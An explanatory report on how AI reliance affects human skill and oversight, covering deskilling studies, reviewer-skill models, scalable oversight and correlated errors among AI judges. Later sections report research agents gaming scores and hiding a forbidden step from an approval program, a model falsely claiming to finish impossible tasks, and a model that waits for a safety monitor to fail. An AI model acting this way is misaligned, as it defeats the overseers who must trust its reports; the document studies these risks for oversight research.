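The researchers recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least once a week for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, everyone used Trio to build two features, and half could use an AI assistant. They then took a 14-question quiz, which the researchers had told them to expect. Anthropic says the quiz focused on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts because the researchers considered these the most important skills for overseeing AI-written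 code.

The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, a gap of between two and three questions. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

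The engineers who worked without AI ran into about three times as many errors, according to PPC Land. This fits the theory well, since they did best on the kind of problem they had practised most. But a manager looking at the finished features and the time they took would have seen almost no difference between the two groups. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that managers tend to mistake AI's output for proof that their organisation still has the underlying ability. The essay has no new data, but the experiment is a small example of how that could happen.

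How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had one. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The highest-scoring group averaged 86%. But only about 26 people had the assistant, so just a handful used it in each way. They also chose how to use it, and someone curious enough to ask how Trio works would probably have learned more without AI too.

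The experiment is good evidence that delegating a task can stop a person from learning it in the short run. The result is more credible because Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want it. But the experiment covered only one library and one short session. An engineer who uses Trio for a year may well catch up, or may keep delegating and fall further behind. The quiz also didn't ask anyone to review a faulty change in a large system, which is closer to what the second engineer on the payment team does.

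*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in other experiments, too, AI repeatedly improved people's immediate performance, while their later performance without it stayed flat or got worse. The results varied widely with the design of the interaction. The paper also cautions that this does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people. Companies have records of millions of people using AI, but those records show people using skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones.

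An employer could narrow this gap fairly cheaply by giving its juniors a short test without AI every six months and comparing each year's intake with the previous one. If the 2026 intake were as good at finding bugs after two years as the 2021 intake was, there would be much less reason to worry. Few employers are likely to have tested the 2021 intake, so most can only begin the comparison now.

### Ways to keep juniors learning

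In Gan's equation, skill depends on how much execution people do, whether or not anybody needs the output. An employer could therefore keep the practice after AI has taken over the work. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Similarly, a payments company could have new engineers find and repair its own past faults, such as the refund code with a changing label. A junior engineer might see more serious faults this way in a month than in a year of ordinary work.

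Simulated practice would probably teach people to recognise known types of fault better than it would teach them judgement in unfamiliar situations, because an exercise can contain only what its designer thought to include. It may therefore miss some of the tacit knowledge on which Ide bases his model, the know-how that experts can't fully put into words and that novices pick up by working next to them.

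This training also costs money. If a junior engineer costs $50 an hour and spends one day a week on exercises, the employer pays about $20,000 a year for work it can't sell. The employer then faces Becker's problem, because a rival can hire the engineer after the training.

AI tutoring would be much cheaper, and the Trio experiment offers some evidence that it could work. The engineers who asked conceptual questions scored about as well as the average engineer without AI, or better. So an assistant that explains before it writes might preserve most of the learning. To test this, researchers would have to assign people to use AI this way instead of letting them choose. An AI tutor can also explain something wrongly, and beginners are the least able to notice.

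The bigger difficulty is that juniors have to want the explanation. Engineers told to double their output will be tempted to take the code and move on. An employer could let juniors use the assistant only for questions during their first months on a new system, and accept slower work from them. In the Trio experiment, this would have slowed the work very little, since the AI saved only about two minutes.

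Governments could subsidize apprenticeships, but the best way to do it depends on the economic model. Under Garicano and Rayo's assumptions, a subsidy would have to replace the income that apprentices used to bring in. Under Ide's, the money may work better if it goes to places with the best experts, since a subsidy for every junior hired could draw novices to firms where there is little to learn. Another option under Ide's model is to lend novices the money for good training, with repayments that depend on later income. But in that model everybody can see how skilled each expert is. A ministry would have to guess who the best experts are, and might end up funding the most famous firms.

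Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work for juniors. The principle is sensible, but it would be hard to apply. A firm may use the same AI subscription to replace a junior's weekly report and to design a new service, and a tax inspector would have to separate the two.

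All of these remedies assume that people need to do the work before they can judge it. That may be wrong, at least for some kinds of checking. Football referees, for example, can judge well without having been great players, and they learn mostly by refereeing. Gan notes that in some economic models, senior people's knowledge is a fixed talent or comes from study separate from junior work. If those models are right, automating junior tasks doesn't harm the later supply of experts, and it might even give people more reason to study the difficult cases.

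Juniors could learn to judge AI output by starting as reviewers. A new engineer who reviews fifty of an agent's changes in a month sees far more code than one who writes five. But reviewers learn only if they find out which of their judgements were wrong. If a fault in the refund code appears only when a payment processor runs slowly, the junior who approved it may have left the company before anyone notices. An experienced colleague would have to check a sample of the reviews, which takes time from the people who are in short supply.

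The Trio experiment gives a slight reason to doubt that seeing AI's work teaches people to judge it. The engineers who delegated saw finished code but still did badly on the quiz. However, nobody had asked them to look for faults, so they got little practice at reviewing. A fairer test would train some beginners by having them write code and others by having them review faulty code with quick feedback, then compare how many new faults each group finds.

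Specialist overseers may have the best chance of learning directly, because a junior employee at an evaluation organization can start by testing a model. But AI is taking over some of their entry-level work too. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, AI agents did most of the transcript reading, which would be a natural first job for a newcomer. Someone who reads only the agents' summaries will need another way to learn what the transcripts should contain.

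## Do experienced people keep the skill to check AI?

Experienced people may get worse at finding errors on their own once they rely on an automated checker, but the evidence is limited and partly contradictory. Most of it comes from colonoscopy and aviation. There seem to be no good long-term measurements of this effect in people who review AI-written code.

In 1983, long before generative AI, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails, but doing that work was what kept the person in practice. Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument as saying that the more the machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to intervene. They think this also applies to people who oversee AI agents.

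If an AI reviewer catches every fault like the double refund for three years, the payments engineer who used to ask where the code creates the refund label may lose the habit of asking. This differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer defers to the AI but could still find the fault without it.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to spot adenomas in late 2021. After that, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

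The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly learned the skill.

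It is much less certain that AI caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though adjusting for age and sex made little difference. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important.

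The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done alone before its introduction. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI. So could a loss of skill, if the doctors also looked less carefully when the software was on. Data from Polish centres without AI over the same months would have helped separate these explanations.

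If the decline is real, trials may also have overstated the software's benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. They suggest that some of this gain may have come from doctors in those trials doing worse than usual without AI. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had used AI before.

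Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits. An eye-tracking experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues gives this some support, since people's eyes moved around less when the software was on. A patient examined without AI is affected the same way whether the doctor has forgotten how to search or got out of the habit, but the difference matters a lot for the remedy, because a habit might return within days.

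### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

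This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it might seem, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may fade after the software is gone. Their trial also can't rule out a modest loss, since its confidence interval means the experienced doctors' true detection rate could have fallen to about 23%. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.

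A third study, from Japan, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years in which they also used AI. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide some loss of skill.

A more troubling pattern in the Japanese data is that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the software than with it, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal that published the data. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Still, something similar could happen in code review. An engineer who is as skilled as ever might be less likely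 to notice the refund label if an AI reviewer has left twenty comments about variable names.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on doctors' use of AI and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on it comes from single studies or weak designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but it doesn't let us predict reliably how much that performance will fall.

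### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Aviation has a longer record, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) covers much of it. (Li Gan also scored the O\*NET tasks for execution and checking, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research.) The paper cites simulator research by Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is.

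Gan and Gan also cite a broader review from 1998, which found that unused cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. This is bad news for people who check AI, because nearly all their work is thinking.

Long experience may not protect people much from losing their skills. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they could fly a manual approach to landing than total flight experience was. This doesn't prove that practice made the difference, since pilots who like flying by hand may both do it more and be better at it. But an employer that relies on its most senior engineers as a fallback should probably ask when they last found a serious fault without help.

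The US aviation regulator responded in 2013 by encouraging airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, as Gan and Gan report, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient. It was also poorly placed to know how often they flew manually, so it couldn't tell whether airlines were following its advice. Software companies could avoid this problem fairly easily, because their systems can record whether the AI reviewer was on when an engineer approved a change.

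### A score for detecting errors

To tell whether reviewers are losing skill, an employer needs a measure that they can't improve just by rejecting more work. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty changes a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes the reviewer rejects. The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.64 for 5%.

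Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes. That reviewer's score is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A second reviewer also catches 80% of faults but rejects half of all sound changes, and scores 0.84. A reviewer who can't tell sound changes from faulty ones scores 0.

Squaring the score makes it possible to add up different sources of evidence, as long as they are independent:

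d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people could detect without special training in the task. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the baseline contributes 0.25 to d′², human skill contributes 2.46 and the checker contributes 6.25. Without the checker, d′² is 2.71 and d′ is about 1.65, so reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of sound changes will catch 50% of faults. With the checker, d′² is 8.96 and they will catch 91%.

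The same calculation can test whether reviewers add anything to the checker. On its own, this checker would catch about 80% of faults at the same false-alarm rate. If reviewers using it also catch only 80%, they are either deferring to it or finding only the faults it already flags.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan use this score in a model of an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker. Each period, the organisation decides how much to spend on keeping the reviewers skilled. It can have them do some of the work by hand, which reduces output, or it can train them. The reviewers lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it.

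If the checker works in one period, it has a 3% chance of being down in the next. Once down, it tends to stay down, so it is unavailable about a fifth of the time. The organisation chooses the level of spending that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

The better the checker is, the fewer errors are left for a more skilled reviewer to catch. Extra skill is therefore worth less while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less of it. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

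| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether. When that checker fails, the organisation's reviewers do only slightly better than people with no special training, who would catch about 13% of errors. The reviewers regain most of their lost skill within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding it at once.

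The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. Buying the best checker is the right decision on average, since the organisation misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% with the worst checker. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm would keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, its reviewers would catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

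These are results from a simulation, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. They depend on several assumptions:

- Human skill and the checker provide independent evidence, and skill is useful even while the checker works.
- More evidence from the checker makes extra human skill less valuable. This can fail when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and the checker is weak, or when a tool gives experts more to interpret.
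- Skill fades without practice or training.
- Someone notices immediately when the checker fails.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working.

How fast skill fades is probably the least certain of these for code review. If an engineer who has reviewed payments code for ten years loses only 2% of her skill in a year, a long failure would be much less dangerous. But few companies would accept a checker that was down a fifth of the time. If failures were rarer, the organisation would have less reason to pay for a fallback, so its reviewers could be even less prepared when a failure came.

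The last assumption matters most to specialist overseers. Some plans for controlling untrusted AI models use an automated monitor to pick out suspicious outputs, which people then audit. A model trying to get something harmful past the auditors would have a strong reason to wait until the monitor failed. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average but 78.5% at the start of a failure. To catch 99% of attempts without the monitor, with 5% false alarms, auditors would need more than six times the skill that the organisation with the intermediate checker maintains. Gan and Gan don't model an AI that waits for the monitor to fail, and they say protecting against one would take more than a reserve of skilled people.

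### How large a reserve?

A promise to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't protect the decisions they make in the meantime. Gan and Gan work out how much skill an organisation needs at the start. Suppose it requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still have 1 in the last period before the training takes effect, they need to start with

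1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The required starting level is the requirement divided by 0.9 once for each period of waiting after the first. If training took ten periods to help instead of four, the starting level would need to be about 2.58 times the requirement.

The extra amount can be fairly modest when measured in faults caught. With the same baseline and false-alarm rate as before, reviewers would need to start out catching about 60% of faults to avoid falling below 50% at any point in those four periods.

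The calculation is more robust than the simulation because it doesn't depend on how organisations choose their spending. But it assumes that people get no useful practice during the failure, and an engineer who suddenly has to review everything by hand might well improve within a week. The organisation would also need less in reserve if the checker came back early or trainees were about to qualify, and more if experienced people were likely to leave.

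### Practice rules and planted errors

Nuclear power and aviation already require recent practice. Under US rules described by Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to stay active. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise dealing with specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

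Counting hours would work badly for people who check AI. An engineer who approves AI-checked changes all day would meet a requirement of seven shifts a quarter without ever having to find a fault alone. The rule would have to count unaided work instead, and specify which tools to switch off. Reviewers don't need to practise without a compiler if only the AI reviewer is likely to fail.

Doctors have proposed something similar in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study. They recommend regular periods with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. They don't think every loss of practice is harmful. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image may spend more on getting a clear view of the whole bowel, which could be worthwhile while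 the software works.

Where real errors are too rare or too hard to confirm, employers can run such audits by planting errors in work that experts have already checked. They can do this in a separate test with the AI reviewer turned off, but people will then know that errors are present and will probably look harder than usual. Errors hidden in everyday work give a better idea of how carefully people normally check, but the AI reviewer may catch them first, and someone has to make sure that none reaches customers.

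Neither kind of test can measure how well people find faults that nobody thought to plant. The planted faults should also resemble the ones people would have to find if the AI failed. If the AI reviewer is likely to fail on an unfamiliar payment system, knowing that engineers can find bugs in the familiar one isn't very useful.

It is still unclear how well any of this preserves skill in people who use AI. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Gan and Gan cite medical education research showing that simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training, so exercises may be able to replace some routine work. A company introducing an AI reviewer could find out more by giving it to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it. If the teams that got it first lost the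 most skill, that would be much stronger evidence of deskilling than comparing one group before and after.

### What would this cost for code reviewers?

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They don't estimate what this would cost a software team. For a rough estimate, suppose the payments company has ten engineers who each work 1,800 hours a year and cost $100 an hour. These figures and the other inputs below are guesses.

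| Measure | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewing | Four hours per engineer every two weeks, half of it extra time | $45,000 |
| Unaided tests | Two five-hour tests per engineer | $10,000 |
| Preparing the tests | 20 new changes per test, two hours each | $8,000 |
| Total | | $63,000 |

That is 3.5% of what the engineers cost. Unaided reviewing accounts for most of it, even though only half of those hours count as extra, since someone would have to review the changes anyway. A company whose AI reviewer saves more time would pay more for the same practice.

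The tests would be fairly imprecise. If each engineer judges ten faulty and ten sound changes, the company gets 100 judgements of each kind per test. Gan and Gan estimate that a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.25 in d′, so a team that catches 50% of faults could appear to catch between about 31% and 69%. The real range would be somewhat wider because everyone judges the same 20 changes. The company could probably detect a collapse like the one in the simulation, but it would miss a gradual decline for years. Ten faults per engineer would also be too few to decide who needs retraining.

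In the simulation, requiring the organisation with the best checker to keep enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure raises its costs by about 15%. Its total costs are still about a third lower than those of the organisation with the intermediate checker, which meets that standard without a requirement. If real costs were similar, employers could adopt excellent checkers and pay to maintain this minimum level of skill out of the savings.

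### Is a fallback needed at all?

Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no people who can work without its checker if, when the checker fails, the organisation can safely delay decisions, suspend the service, use a second checker or bring in outside experts in time.

For a lot of software this is a strong argument. The payments company can delay the release of its partial refunds feature until the AI reviewer is back. If the AI that writes the code comes from the same supplier, both may go down together, leaving little new code to review. If each day without releases costs the company $15,000, waiting two days a year would cost $30,000, less than half the price of the practice programme. The programme would be cheaper only if the reviewer were down for more than about four days a year, and even then the engineers would miss some faults.

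A middle course is to keep working but reject anything doubtful. In the simulation, when the best checker fails, reviewers at the organisation that uses it catch 21.5% of errors if they wrongly reject 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they wrongly reject 20%.

Pausing is much less attractive when the work is urgent. A hospital can postpone some colonoscopies, but not a scan for bleeding in the brain. An engineer whose system is issuing refunds twice can stop new releases, but still has to find the fault. Employers that do urgent work have the best reason to pay for regular practice without AI, though they could limit it to the few people who would handle emergencies.

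A second checker is little help if it makes the same errors as the first, for example because both rely on the same incorrect description of how a payment processor works.

Pausing work or switching checkers also requires someone to notice that the first checker has failed. An outage is obvious, but a checker may keep approving changes after the code has moved into an area the checker handles badly. Gan and Gan recommend regularly scoring the checker on new cases drawn from current work, which would reveal this kind of failure. Someone has to decide, without relying on the checker, which of those cases contain faults. So even a company that plans to stop work whenever its checker fails needs a few people who can still review code without it.

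## Could AI systems do the overseeing instead?

AI can probably take over much of the checking where people can state in advance what a correct result looks like. There is less reason to trust it with the rest, partly because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. The skill forecasts could therefore be wrong either because AI checks most of the work and employers need far fewer overseers than expected, or because AI produces work too complex for any trained person to judge.

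### Helping people judge work they couldn't do

Scalable oversight is a set of methods, usually AI-assisted, for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge alone. In critique, an AI model points out possible flaws and a person decides which are real. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

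These methods are hard to test, because if a task is beyond people, nobody can score the result. Researchers avoid this problem with "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They pick a task that experts can do but the participants can't, have the participants supervise an AI system on it, and use the experts' answers only for scoring.

In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, people checked factual claims made by AI. Choosing between an AI checker's verdict and a person's, based on how confident the AI was, gave better results than relying on either alone. An AI assistant made people more accurate still. They relied on it too much when they saw its verdict and explanation, but trusted it more sensibly when they saw only the evidence it had found. In the payment example, an AI reviewer might help the engineer more by showing where the code creates the refund label than by reporting that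 the change is safe.

It isn't clear how widely this works. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests the same idea on several kinds of task, choosing between the human and AI answers to each item based on how confident each is. People improve the results only where their errors differ from the AI's, and according to the paper, researchers haven't yet identified the tasks where human judgement still improves on the best models.

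*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two less encouraging experiments. In the first, participants judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually right. None of the methods tested helped them overall, although showing them arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In the second, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalyses some earlier, more hopeful results and concludes that people probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

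Debate has done better than the alternatives in tests where AI models oversee other AI models. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was 400 Elo points ahead, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and at most 14% of the time in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. A success rate near 50% is a poor standard for releasing a model, though real overseers can ask for more evidence or refuse to decide.

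Another approach makes use of many narrow experts. A patient's illness might belong to any of several specialties, and a cardiologist who can't name it may still be able to say that it isn't a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial answers. In the simplest case, there are K possible diagnoses, and for each patient a specialist rules out one wrong diagnosis, chosen at random. If the system's own diagnosis turns out to be the one ruled out in a share q of cases, then

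accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With five possible diagnoses and a match in 3% of cases, the system is right about 88% of the time. Estimating this accuracy to within three percentage points would take about 2,000 cases, compared with about 450 if somebody knew every correct diagnosis. The method also measures only the system's overall accuracy and leaves most individual errors unidentified. But it would let a hospital test an AI system that no single doctor on its staff is competent to judge.

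### How much safety research can AI do?

AI systems can already do some of the work of specialist overseers and of the researchers those overseers depend on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to attempts to get round safety rules.

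Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate program. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and perfect performance the method had closed. The best methods improved all ten behaviours, both on the tests the agents were targeting and on tests they had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

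Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%. This comparison favors the agents, because their figure comes from the best of many attempts, while the human figure is an average of six people's proposals. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead on deception was only 20%. The people also had at most eight hours and couldn't run their ideas and revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. It is still impressive that an agent costing about $4 an hour can produce methods this good, when the researchers were paid $150.

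Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results. People contributed by deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them. An automated researcher can't improve a model's score on a danger that nobody has built a test for. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest training AI to predict new failures and write tests for them, so AI may come to do this part of the work too.

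The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that approved their plans. The agents and the monitor were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model recognises in its own work. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, but says that future models might not do so.

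In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Scalable oversight is meant for cases like this, where a weaker system improves a stronger one, but the test covered only the same ten behaviours.

### What the developers say about their own research

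Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

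These are the developers' own measures, which no outsider has confirmed, and they count different things. OpenAI reports 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats this as a measure of how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, since it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. Anthropic doesn't yet believe AI has doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

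One reason may be that people still have to check the results. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If people rescued over half of OpenAI's successful tasks, it matters a great deal how skilled they were. It takes an expert to notice that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing, whereas anyone can restart a stopped agent.

### Why safety research is hard to hand over

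Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automated safety research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as fixing a bug, where experts can reliably agree whether the answer is right, from fuzzy ones. Judging whether a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well once deployed is a fuzzy task, and people often get it wrong. Developers can't find out by releasing the model, because a failure might be catastrophic.

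Somebody also has to combine many findings into one verdict, which can be wrong even if every finding is reasonable. Five pieces of evidence that a model is safe may be worth little more than one if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-made research to have more of these hidden connections between findings, since the same model may have produced all of it.

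They also expect its errors to be harder to spot, because training on human feedback removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes will be ones a person would rarely make, such as naming a test file in a way that tells the model it is being tested. Later, AI systems may defend a safety claim with arguments that no human can follow, and more training for overseers would then help little.

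There is little direct evidence for this argument about safety research itself, but current models do misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed an impossible coding task 29% of the time. The testers could catch this because they knew the task was impossible, but a safety researcher who asks an AI system whether a new model is hiding its intentions won't know the answer beforehand.

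The two papers conflict less than a reader might expect from their titles. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good tests, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues to explain why their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. So automation may soon reduce the number of people who look for fixes to known problems, while adding to the work of those who judge whether the tests measure what they should.

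### When the checkers make the same mistakes

An organisation could use several AI checkers and trust an output only if they agree. Several studies have measured how often such checkers are wrong together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

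Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers on questions it got wrong itself. A developer that grades a new model with an older one could therefore get a score that is too high or too low.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information a panel of AI judges provides. The judges saw two responses to the same request and had to choose the better one. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

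n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. Three of the best commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their correlation was 0.56. Together they were worth about 1.4 judges.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 8% of the faults in a company's code. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same fault 0.6% of the time. If their misses had a correlation of 0.56, that would rise to nearly 5%. The second reviewer would still help, but a manager who assumed the misses were unrelated would expect far fewer faults to get through than actually do.

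On a second set of questions, about safety, the same three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding weaker models helped a little, because their errors overlapped less with those of the strong ones. A panel of six commercial and five open models reached 71%. But on the first set, the larger panel did slightly worse than the three strong models alone.

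Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers, which would make accurate judges all appear wrong on the same items. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge made unrelated mistakes on another 3% of items, the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of almost 0.6, about as high as the one Hossain and colleagues found. When they deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the answers to test for this, the correlation barely changed. But they used the weaker judges, which make so many real errors that a few bad answers would have little effect. The exact correlation for the best models is therefore uncertain.

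*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge, built specifically to make decisions, but the study could not determine how much of this was due to disagreement among the human raters. A company that gets such a result has to bring in people to find out whether the error is in its automated judges or in the human ratings used to check them.

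In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu worry about firms that skip this step. They expect that as computing gets cheaper, checking by AI will cost less than checking by an expert, so more output will count as checked. If the checker shares the blind spots of the system that did the work, the firm's records will look better while its errors accumulate. The economists assume that this effect is large. The measurements suggest that models' blind spots do overlap, but not completely, since strong models still differ in some of their mistakes.

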